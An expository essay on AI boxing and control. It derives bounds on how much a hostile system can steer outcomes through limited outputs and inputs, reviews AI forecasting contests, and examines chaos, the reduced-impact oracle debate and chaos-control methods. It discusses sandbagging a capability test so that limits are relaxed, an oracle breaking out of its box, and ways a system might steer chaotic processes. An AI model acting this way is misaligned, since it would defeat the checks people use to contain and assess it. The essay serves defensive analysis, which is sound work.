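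The first half of the probability bound's derivation is enough for this. Whether or not the system can see the state, the chance of an outcome E satisfies

P(E) ≤ the sum, over all outputs o, of P(E | o)

where P(E | o) is the chance of E if the system gives output o in every state. There are 2^n terms, and none is larger than the chance under the best fixed output. Seeing the state can therefore make an outcome at most 2^n times as likely as the best fixed output would.

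Suppose contamination in the laboratory's storeroom makes one of the 1,024 compounds poisonous each day, at random. A system that always gives the same answer names the poison one day in 1,024 on average. A hostile system that can see the contamination can name it every day, 1,024 times as often.

A limit on what the system can see works in the same way. If the system's observation can take only 2^k values, a similar sum with 2^k terms shows that the system can make an outcome at most 2^k times as likely as the best fixed output would. A system that can see only which of 16 shelves is contaminated has 4 bits of information, so it names the poison at most 16 times in 1,024, or about 1.6% of the time. The smaller of the number of input bits and the number of output bits sets the limit.

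The limit on inputs has to apply on every occasion, not just on average. A system that learns the exact position of the poison one day in ten, and nothing on the other days, receives an average of 1 bit a day and names the poison on about 10% of days. Under a strict cap of 1 bit a day, it could name the poison on at most 0.2% of days.

The best fixed output also reflects everything the system learned before observing the state. If one compound on the list is always poisonous and the system learned this from a textbook during training, the best fixed output already names that compound. Seeing the state of the laboratory adds nothing, and blocking the system's view wouldn't stop it from naming the compound.

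### Limiting what the system can learn

Proponents of input boxing respond to the password example by arguing that a password is useful only because it gives access to further information and actions. At any given moment, the system can use only the password and what it already knew, so they think the box still works if it also blocks that further access.

Tracking how much information the system has available makes the estimate more precise. The system starts with some information from its training, gains more from its sensors and uses some up when it acts. Every dangerous action requires a minimum amount of information about the outside world. The system stays in the box as long as it has less information than the easiest escape requires, however intelligent it is, because intelligence can extract information from data but can't add any.

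The reply works against a thief who has to read the files behind a lock to find out what is worth stealing. It fails if whatever is behind the lock does harm by itself. For example, someone who enters a code that opens every cell in a prison doesn't have to do anything more. The minimum number of bits needed for an escape can therefore be as small as the length of the shortest dangerous code, and it is as hard to estimate as the length of the shortest dangerous message a low-bandwidth oracle could send.

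Cutting off a system's inputs is also harder than cutting off its outputs. A low-resolution camera meant only to show the system its instructions may pick up vibrations from nearby voices, and a sufficiently capable system might extract speech from them. Training is a larger source of information. A language model is trained on much of what people have written about chemistry, computer security and persuasion, so it already has most of what it would need before anyone isolates it.

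A milder proposal is to delay the inputs, for example by giving the system only information that is at least 24 hours old. This would severely hamper a system trying to manipulate the stock market, but it would make no difference to the laboratory, because a compound's toxicity doesn't change from day to day.

### How well AI systems forecast

Any estimate of r for a current system has to start from how well AI systems make predictions in general. The most direct evidence comes from public forecasting contests, where AI systems have improved very quickly.

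Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between its best human forecasters, called Pros, and AI systems built by the public. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time.

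When the answer to a yes/no question is yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of −0.26 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, or about 18% less probability. By spring 2026 their score had risen to −1.25, which was also too close to zero to show that the Pros were better.

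The human team's best members still have an edge over single bots. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Bot quality also varies a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a checker shouldn't assume that an average system predicts as well as the best ones, or that a leading laboratory's system is average.

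ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Some of the test's questions come from databases, such as economic statistics and share prices, where a system can look up long histories and calculate how often something has happened. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. The other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. On those, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

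The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how well the same people would do on newer questions. It acknowledged that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new forecasts in the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will move whenever the market does, while a good human forecaster can resist overreacting to the news. Its example is a question about the US Federal Reserve on which its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. It also writes that Metaculus's Pros have won every contest "by a large margin", but the results of the two 2026 seasons don't support this.

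ForecastBench shows systems the current price on market questions, and they can copy it without any foresight. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none has clearly beaten it. A system in the laboratory would have no market price to copy, so it might do much worse.

Copying can't explain AI systems' results in contests where the best people compete with the same access to news and markets. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. On August 20, 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems.

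### From contests to a particular laboratory

An AI system that forecasts only as well as the best humans can still be more dangerous than a good human forecaster with the same access, because it can easily assess far more options. In the bell-curve model, a person who has time to study eight compounds carefully and picks the best gains 1.4r standard deviations. A system with the same r that studies a million gains 4.9r.

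The contests also measure a different kind of foresight from the one a hostile system in the laboratory would need. Metaculus's spring questions covered public events that thousands of people write about, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and how warm March would be. Most of the questions resolve within months, so the contests show little about effects that take ten years. It would be hard to predict from news articles whether a chemical poisons patients slowly, but a system trained on toxicity data might predict it well.

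The contests also don't test how well a system can predict one particular chemist's reaction to one particular answer. That reaction may be easier or harder to predict than a public event, depending on the laboratory's procedure. If the chemists always make the compound that the system names, the system doesn't need to predict their reaction at all. If they discuss the answer, compare it with their own favorite and sometimes overrule it, the system has to predict the discussion too. A strict procedure makes the output easier to count, but it also makes the consequences easier for the system to steer. The laboratory can get some of the benefits of both strict and loose procedures by fixing the output format and leaving the response to people's judgment.

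For the chemistry, the laboratory can test the system's foresight directly by asking it to predict the toxicity of compounds that the laboratory has tested but never published, then calculating the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. Even 200 compounds give only a rough estimate, because an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.24. At 0.24, the hostile system with a 20-bit output would name a lethal compound about nine times as often as at 0.1.

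Such a test also depends on the system trying its best. A system that wanted the chemists to relax the limit on its output could forecast badly on purpose, so a low score is much weaker evidence of its ability than a high one. Correlation over ordinary compounds may also miss skill at the extremes, since a system could be poor at ranking mild irritants but excellent at recognizing nerve agents.

The estimate also goes out of date quickly. In the second quarter of 2025 the best bots were about 20 points behind the Pros, and within a year the gap had almost closed. A laboratory that allowed itself a million compounds because its system forecast badly could lose that protection when the system is next upgraded, even if the list, the format and the chemists' procedures stayed the same. It is safer to assume that r is 1 unless there is a reason why no forecaster, however skilled, could predict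 the outcome. In a few cases, the physics of the process is such a reason.

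## When chaos stops the system from knowing what its output will do

A process is chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. Two runs that begin almost identically soon become very different, even if the process involves no randomness. Nobody can measure a starting point perfectly, so nobody can predict a chaotic process far ahead, however intelligent they are. If the path from a system's output to some outcome passes through enough chaos, the system can't tell which output leads to that outcome.

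### Errors that double at every step

The logistic map is a simple example of how this works. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and then does the same to the result. (The general form is rx(1 − x), which is fully chaotic at r = 4.) Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943.

Suppose a second run starts at 0.300001. After ten steps the two runs are at 0.0434 and 0.0430. After 20 steps they are at 0.94 and 0.03.

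One step of the map x → 4x(1 − x) multiplies a tiny gap between two runs by |4 − 8x|, which ranges from 0 to 4. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the base-2 logarithm of this factor. Here it is exactly 1 bit per step, so the gap doubles on average. This is because if x = sin²(φ), then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2φ), so every step doubles the angle φ. If we write the angle in binary, as a fraction of a half-turn, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the one that crosses the binary point, so someone who knows only the first 30 digits of the starting angle knows none of the digits that remain after 30 steps.

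The prediction horizon is how long a forecast stays useful:

steps = log2(largest acceptable error / starting error) / Lyapunov exponent

Measuring the starting point about a thousand times more precisely gives ten more bits, enough to predict ten more steps. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only 20 steps. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe these as logarithmic returns. Faster computers don't help once the arithmetic is accurate enough, because the measurements don't contain the missing digits.

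Suppose a system's yes/no answer decides whether somebody adds 0.000001 to x, and the system knows x to within 0.0001. The answer takes about 20 steps to make a large difference, but the system can forecast x for only about 13, so it can't predict what that difference will be. Adding 0.01 instead would make a large difference after about seven steps, and the system could predict that difference for roughly another seven. A system can therefore steer a chaotic process with a single push only if the push is larger than the system's uncertainty about that process.

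### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, did the same calculation for a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path misses the center of a disk by a distance b. It hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes this angle by at least db/R. The bounce doubles the error in direction, and the ball then travels at least 5 cm to the next disk, where its path is off by at least

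(2L/R) × db = 5 × db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, or about 2.3 bits. If the starting error is the width of an atom, 10^-10 meters, 12 bounces increase it about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. If the launch is accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, the error exceeds the radius by the fourth bounce.

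Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle allows the position to be known about ten million times more precisely. But this would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, so it hardly affects the argument.

Heninger concluded that chaos limits how well any intelligence can play pinball, but conceded that good players get around this limit. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, avoiding the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. Critics replied that this concession defeats the conclusion. The 12-bounce limit applies to predicting the ball's path between the disks, and a player who keeps the ball away from the disks can go on scoring. Someone who cared only about the score could also use a magnet, or open the machine and change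 the display.

The critics are right about scores, as the calculation is about the ball. For a checker, it matters whether the system can choose an output that avoids the chaos. A hostile system that could cause harm only through the bounces would fail, but one that could also choose a ramp would do that instead.

### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Weather is the best-studied chaotic process that people care about. By the usual estimate, nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The two-week figure was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

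A 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang tested the limit with two of the world's best weather models and nearly perfect starting data. According to Penn State's *Predictability limit*, the study found that day-to-day forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days, and that better technology could add four or five more. The two-week figure is an average. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) notes that errors sometimes grow explosively, so a particular forecast can fail much sooner.

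Many meteorologists think the weather is harder to predict than the logistic map, where ten more bits of precision always extend the prediction by ten steps. In the atmosphere, small errors seem to grow faster than large ones, because storm clouds change much more quickly than the weather systems that contain them. Suppose the first ten extra bits extended the forecast by five days, the next ten by two and a half, and so on, halving each time. The total extension could never exceed ten days, even with unlimited precision. Some researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stricter kind of limit.

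AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim used one, GraphCast, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They knew what weather had followed, so they adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched it as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. With more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and were useful for 27.5 days.

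Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's fell by 62%.

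Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), suggests that both explanations are partly true. They first adjusted GraphCast itself, leaving the starting states unchanged, and got a similar improvement. They then adjusted both the model and the starting states, but accepted a change to a starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' error reductions from 64% to 10%. So some of the adjustments probably do bring the starting state closer to the real atmosphere, but the evidence for a month of predictability is much weaker than the 33-day figure suggests.

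AI models may forecast well partly because they leave out the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the omission to training data that lack small, fast processes. The paper tests this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on coarse records of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about eight times too small, and it predicted the slow variables much better than a model trained on the full data. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they amplify.

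Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something more like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can make a new error at each one.

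Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the same effect in four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The models didn't properly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, but the test covered only one starting date.

Other estimates of the limit are much longer. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports that Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth calculated a limit of about 129 days. Sunlight brings quantum randomness into the atmosphere, and they argue that no information about the starting state can survive once sunlight has replaced all the atmosphere's energy. This is an upper limit, and nobody has come close to it. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a December 4 announcement from the European weather center ECMWF, describes experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range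 usually concern averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than normal. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a year and found three kinds of failure, in which the forecasts blew up, drifted or lost the seasons.

Even the longest of these limits would be little help to a system trying to steer a storm with something as small as a sneeze. Errors in measurements of the atmosphere are far larger than a sneeze, so they grow to the size of a storm sooner, and the forecast fails before the sneeze starts to matter. A model without the butterfly effect would not help at all, because it would wrongly predict that the sneeze hardly matters.

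### The sneeze and the hurricane

In 2012 this example became central to an argument about AI safety. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) proposed penalizing an AI for how much it changes the world. In this setup, a random event either lets the AI's work through or erases it. The AI estimates the probabilities of future events in both cases, and the penalty depends on how much the two sets of estimates differ.

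Armstrong saw that chaos affects how this calculation should be done. Suppose the AI's work would shift a hurricane to some other place, but nobody can say where. The futures with and without the AI's work will certainly differ. But the probability of a hurricane in any particular place is the same in both, so an AI that estimates each probability first and then subtracts finds almost no difference.

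In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty would be dangerous because an AI trying to keep the world as it would have been might use nanotechnology on a huge scale to cancel its own butterfly effects. Paul Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons around inside a computer may eventually change the weather, but it doesn't noticeably change what the AI expects the weather to be.

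Yudkowsky answered with a story in which someone asks an oracle whether a certain Turing machine halts, and the oracle says "yes". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To undo its impact, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano accepted that the sneeze might be one of the causes of what happened, but said it didn't change the probability of a hurricane. He compared a hurricane to the XOR, or parity, of a million events, which depends on whether the number that happen is odd or even. Changing any one of them changes the result, so each one is a cause. But for someone who doesn't know how all the others turned out, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

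The commenter wedrifid objected that, in the story, a hurricane would have happened without the sneeze and did not happen with it, and that a "background probability" exists only in the mind of somebody who doesn't know enough. Both were right, because wedrifid was describing what the sneeze caused and Christiano what anyone could have foreseen. An oracle can steer outcomes only if it can foresee them, and a penalty based on its beliefs measures only what it can foresee.

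They also disagreed about how much knowledge would be enough. Christiano said the system would need nearly perfect information about nearly all the events. Wedrifid said any information about each event would give the system some advantage. This is true, but the advantage is extremely small.

Suppose a system knows how each of 1,000 other events will turn out with 99% confidence, and that its errors are independent. For one event, its chance of being right exceeds its chance of being wrong by 0.98. For two events, it gets the combined parity right if it is right about both or wrong about both, and the difference is 0.98². For 1,000 events, the difference is

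0.98^1000 ≈ 0.0000000017

or about two in a billion. If the system then chose whether to cause the sneeze, it would get the result it wanted about 50.00000008% of the time. Its one-bit output would achieve about two billionths of a bit of optimization.

To succeed three times out of four, the system would need about 99.97% confidence in each of the 1,000 events. With a million events, its chance of being wrong about each one could be no more than about one in three million.

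The comparison between hurricanes and parities holds only for the many influences too small for anyone to track. Real hurricanes also need warm water, and someone who could cool a large area of the ocean would change the odds considerably without knowing anything about sneezes. Christiano claimed more generally that the argument works as long as a hurricane is sensitive enough to many of these small influences.

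John Wentworth gives a related account of why weather forecasters can ignore butterflies. Suppose someone wants to know whether the sum of a long list of random numbers from 1 to 10 is even or odd. If a single number is missing, the others give no information about the answer. If the numbers are biased toward even or odd, more of them have to be missing before the rest become nearly useless. For example, if each number is five times as likely to be even as odd, one missing number still allows a good guess, but with ten missing, the probabilities of an even and an odd sum differ by only about 1.7 percentage points.

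Wentworth concludes that noise can make a large system easier to think about. If a process is insensitive to a detail, a rough estimate of that detail is enough. If it is sensitive to a great many details and some are missing, knowing the rest doesn't help, so the forecaster can drop them all and work with averages. AI weather models that learn from coarse data seem to benefit from something similar.

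### A predictable chain

After the argument about parity, wedrifid proposed an example in which the oracle could foresee the consequences. Someone asks whether another Turing machine halts, and the machine is designed so that a "yes" proves a theorem. The researchers don't yet realize that the theorem leads to a new understanding of some piece of physics, which makes a new energy technology possible. The oracle can use its knowledge of psychology and economics to work out a few likely ways the world would develop from there. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, because it would reveal how important the answer was.

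Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and suggested a version in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with their partner. The oracle then goes to great lengths to reunite the couple.

Uncertainty reduces the oracle's influence much less through such a chain than through a parity. Suppose the chain has five links, each with an 80% chance of holding, and the technology appears only if all five hold. The oracle's "yes" then brings it about 33% of the time. The oracle has some influence despite being unsure about every link, while the system with 99% confidence in each of 1,000 events had almost none. Chains of human reasoning are also less sensitive to small disturbances. For example, a physicist who sneezes while reading a proof can still understand it.

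Christiano replied that the version under discussion avoided this problem by penalizing only effects within the next hour. People would erase everything in the computer except the answer, and wouldn't read it until the hour was over. But Christiano doubted that anyone could stop the AI from choosing its answer maliciously. Yudkowsky then asked whether the proposal was any different from giving the AI goals that end after an hour, limiting its output to N bits and destroying the computer. If it isn't, the impact penalty contributes little, and safety depends mainly on the short output and on what people do after reading it.

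### How chaos changes the bounds

Chaos doesn't change the counting bound, but it makes the possible futures differ more. Most of the laboratory's compounds do nothing, so without chaos, making one of them instead of another might lead to almost the same future, whereas with chaos, the slight differences in the chemist's movements eventually lead to different storms.

Chaos prevents the system from choosing its output based on the weather that will follow. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of a major hurricane next year. The probability bound for a 10-bit output is 2^10 times 2%, far above 100%, so it doesn't rule out a system that could choose to cause the hurricane. But if the output can affect the hurricane only through disturbances too small for anyone to measure, the chance stays at 2% whichever output the system gives. The checker can then ignore the factor of 2^10.

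That reasoning covers only outcomes the system can't reach in any other way. Number 611 poisons patients through ordinary chemistry. The molecules in a patient's blood collide chaotically, but the collisions average out, so the patient still dies.

Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic process are often predictable even when nobody can predict what the process will do. A casino can count on making money over a year without being able to predict any single spin of a roulette wheel. A system that couldn't direct a storm toward a city could still recommend something that would warm the ocean and make storms more common. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic processes the statistics themselves change unpredictably, in which case a system couldn't rely on them.

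Chaos also doesn't prevent unintended changes. The sneeze in Yudkowsky's story could just as easily have caused a hurricane that the oracle hadn't planned, and the harm to Florida would have been the same. On average, though, such accidents add nothing to the risk if the disturbance is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. They do add risk where most disturbances are harmful, as in an aircraft landing.

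### Are people and history chaotic?

Some stories about dangerous AI assume that the system can predict people's behavior far in advance. In one, a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with the AI in control of deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls this kind of argument ridiculous because at least one link in such a chain will be chaotic.

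This seems right for a plan that depends on a tone of voice. AI Impacts extends the point to people's behavior in general. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and their Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is usually less than a second. If the whole brain amplifies errors in this way, even an extremely accurate copy would stop matching the original within about a second. In that case, a system couldn't find the perfect message for somebody by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person.

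But a short Lyapunov time in the neurons doesn't make everything a person does unpredictable. Chemists who always make the compound the system names are easy to predict, whatever their individual neurons are doing. AI Impacts accepts that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic and that chaotic parts may have predictable statistics. It adds that people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the same position, because their brains are alike.

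Chaos is also hard to tell from noise in recordings of the whole brain, so nobody knows how far the chaos in single neurons affects behavior. AI Impacts suggested comparing its conclusion with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not done so. Advertising and fraud seem at least as relevant, since both work well without predicting what a particular person's neurons will do. They can do this because the advertiser or fraudster needs only a small share of a large audience to respond.

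Whether a process is chaotic matters less than how many Lyapunov times separate the output from the outcome. The flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may well be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos doesn't limit predictions about it over a human lifetime.

History is harder to judge. The best argument that it is chaotic starts with conception. About 100 million genetically different sperm compete to fertilize an egg, so a delay of a minute could produce a different child. That child would grow up to meet different people and affect when they had children, and after enough generations almost everyone alive would be a different person. If Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning to conceive a child, probably none of the people now alive would exist.

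By this argument, even the laboratory's 10-bit answer may eventually decide who is born. If it keeps a chemist at work for an extra hour, the chemist's next child may be a different person. But the system can't choose that person's character, for the same reason that it can't choose the weather.

Many features of history depend less on who is born. If Einstein had never lived, somebody else would probably have discovered relativity, but only Dostoevsky would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. It's less clear how much wars, religions and empires depend on particular people. One objection to the conception argument is that many traits are heritable, so a different child of the same parents might have behaved much the same. But siblings often differ greatly, and a different conception has about an even chance of producing a child of the other sex, which has mattered a lot in families that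 wanted a male heir.

A system that wanted to influence the distant future would therefore do better to work through technology or institutions than by influencing who is born. Publishing the design of a weapon has fairly predictable effects, whoever is alive to use it. A system that answers only once has to foresee the whole path from its answer to the outcome, while one that can watch what happens and answer again has to foresee only as far as its next answer.

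## When small pushes can steer a chaotic system

Chaos may even help an AI system that can observe the results and respond again, because a process that amplifies small errors also amplifies small corrections. Physicists have used this since 1990 to control chaotic equipment with very small adjustments. A short prediction horizon is therefore reassuring only if the system has few chances to observe and respond.

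### Waiting near the target

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes the best-known method. A chaotic process typically contains infinitely many regular cycles, and it would repeat any of them forever if it landed on one exactly. The cycles are unstable, so the process comes close to one, follows it briefly and drifts away. The controller chooses a useful cycle, waits for the process to come near it, and then keeps the process there with small changes to something adjustable, such as a voltage.

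The logistic map shows how this works. With r = 4, the value 0.75 repeats itself, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A run that reaches 0.751 doesn't stay nearby, since the gap roughly doubles at each step and switches sides, giving 0.748, then 0.754, then 0.742. Suppose a controller can change r slightly for one step at a time. When x is 0.751, it needs the r that satisfies

r × 0.751 × 0.249 = 0.75

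which is about 4.0107. One step at that setting puts x back at 0.75, and r can return to 4. Noise will soon move x off again, so the controller keeps measuring and repeating the calculation. If noise throws x too far away for a small change in r to correct, the controller leaves r at 4 and waits for the next close approach.

Smaller adjustments to r require longer waits. If r can change by at most 0.01, x has to come within about 0.0009 of 0.75 before the controller can hold it there, which takes about 1,450 steps on average from a random start. If r can change by at most 0.001, the wait is about 14,500 steps.

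When a process has several variables, it usually moves toward a cycle along some directions and away from it along others. The controller has to cancel only the movement away, because the rest dies out on its own. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a chaotic process with two variables, from 128 random starting points, and the waiting times followed their formula fairly well. For their main example, the formula implies that cutting the largest allowed push to a tenth makes the wait about 15 times longer.

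The method doesn't require the equations of the process. A controller can work out the cycles, and how they respond to adjustments, from a recording of a single measured quantity. Old logs might therefore be enough for an AI system to control a piece of equipment, and a checker shouldn't rule this out just because nobody has given the system a model of that equipment.

Ott and colleagues argued that chaos "can be a great advantage" to a designer. Slight adjustments only slightly change a machine that runs in a stable cycle, but they can hold a chaotic machine in any one of many cycles. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) gives an example using the logistic map at r = 3.8, where a controller first holds x in a cycle that alternates between 0.3737 and 0.8894. To switch x to a steady value of 0.7368, the controller stops making corrections, lets x wander, and resumes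 them when x comes close to the new value.

### Results in the laboratory

In the first experiment to use the method, William Ditto's group controlled a magnetic ribbon that bends back and forth chaotically in a changing magnetic field (reviewed by Boccaletti and colleagues). With adjustments of at most 9%, they kept the ribbon in a regular cycle for more than 200,000 oscillations, or about 64 hours. This shows that the method can work for a long time despite ordinary laboratory noise.

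In a chaotic electronic circuit built around a diode, adjustments of about 0.5% were enough to hold simple cycles, but cycles that repeat only after many oscillations needed about 10%, which distorted them noticeably. Another group held a chemical reaction in a steady cycle for about half an hour by adjusting the flow of ingredients.

A laser was harder to control, because its output changes about as fast as a computer could calculate the corrections. Rajarshi Roy's group used a simpler rule, sending pulses proportional to the difference between the laser's output and a reference value. When the chaos was weak, adjustments of a few percent were enough to stabilize several different cycles. When it was strong, the group could still produce a steady beam, but lost control if they changed the laser's power without retuning the controller.

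These were all small pieces of equipment with a good sensor and something easy to adjust. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still described controlling patterns spread out in space, such as those in turbulent fluids, as an open question.

### Pushing the process toward the target

Waiting for a chaotic process to come near a target can take too long, especially if the process rarely visits that region. A method called targeting uses chaos to shorten the wait. The controller computes where several slightly different pushes would lead and chooses one that leads to the target. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced a version that needs only one small change to one adjustable quantity, and derived a formula for the time needed to reach the target. In simulations, this version still worked with a little noise or a slightly wrong model.

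Small pushes can greatly shorten the time a chaotic system takes to reach a target. In one simulated process in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), reaching the target would typically take 10 billion units of time without control, and took about 10 with it. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first demonstration of targeting in a real experiment in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992). Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) showed, in a simulated mechanical system with four variables, that targeting also works when errors grow in more than one direction. Simulations of a repeatedly kicked double rotor reached their targets in as few as 12 steps on average, compared with 10,000 or more without steering.

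The most famous real example is NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft, launched in 1978. It spent its first years studying the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun, where their gravity and the spacecraft's own motion balance. When that mission ended, flight controllers used small burns of leftover fuel to send it looping around the Earth and past the Moon. After the last of five lunar flybys, in December 1983, it left for the comet Giacobini–Zinner, and in September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to meet a comet.

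ISEE-3 did not carry enough fuel to reach its destination directly. Near the Earth and the Moon, a small change in speed can greatly change a spacecraft's path, and the Moon's gravity supplied most of the energy. This kind of amplification makes a short output dangerous, but the flight controllers could use it only because they knew the gravitational field extremely well and tracked the spacecraft throughout.

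### Simulated weather

In 2002 the atmospheric scientist Ross Hoffman proposed applying this idea to the weather. If the atmosphere is so sensitive, many small, carefully chosen disturbances might weaken or divert a storm. A 2005 study used 4D-Var to look for changes to a simulated hurricane that would reduce its damage. Weather centers normally use this method to adjust a forecast's starting state until the forecast fits the observations.

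Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a more systematic test, the control simulation experiment. One computer run plays the part of the real weather. The controller receives only imperfect measurements of that run, makes a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and looks for one that avoids the unwanted event. It then applies a small push to the "real" run toward that forecast, measures again and repeats.

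The experiment tried to keep Lorenz's 1963 model, which has three variables and switches irregularly between two kinds of behavior, in one of the two. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reran the experiment and reported that the original method worked best with a push of 0.05 and forecasts 300 steps ahead, and didn't work with forecasts shorter than 200 steps. That push is very small compared with the range of the model's main variable, which swings between about −20 and 20.

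The push was also only a few percent of the typical measurement error. This is consistent with the rule that a push must be larger than the system's uncertainty, because that rule applies to a single push. Here the controller pushed repeatedly and combined each new measurement with its earlier forecasts, so its estimate of the state was much more accurate than any one measurement.

The 2024 paper's own method achieves better control with smaller pushes at the same forecast length. It also works with shorter forecasts, but then needs larger pushes, because chaos has less time to amplify them.

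Later experiments used a somewhat larger model, Lorenz-96, whose 40 variables represent points around a circle of latitude. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), part of a Japanese government program that aims to control extreme weather by 2050, tested its method on this model with 40 parallel forecasts. Such models are useful for comparing methods, but results from them are weak evidence about whether anyone could divert a typhoon. The real atmosphere has millions of times more variables, measurements cover it unevenly, and nobody can push it wherever a push is calculated to help.

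*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that most of the follow-up work used such toy models. It also reports that some experiments could not reliably find small pushes that exploit chaos, even with a forecasting model that perfectly copied the simulated atmosphere. The evidence so far suggests that small pushes can control simplified weather models, but researchers are still working on controlling real storms.

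### Knowing 25 digits to use five

The logistic map at r = 4 shows how much a controller has to know. The map is easiest to follow through the binary digits of the angle φ, which shift one place to the left at each step. Two angles can give the same x, so this example treats the angle as the state.

A push smaller than 2^-20, or about a millionth of a half-turn, doubles at each step, so after 20 steps the possible pushes cover the whole range. Suppose a system can choose one of 32 pushes, which is a 5-bit output, in equal steps of 2^-25:

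0, 1 × 2^-25, 2 × 2^-25, ..., 31 × 2^-25

After 20 steps these have grown to 0, 1/32, 2/32 and so on up to 31/32 of a half-turn. The 32 outputs therefore lead to 32 endpoints spread evenly over the range, although telling the 32 cases apart at the start would have required a very precise instrument.

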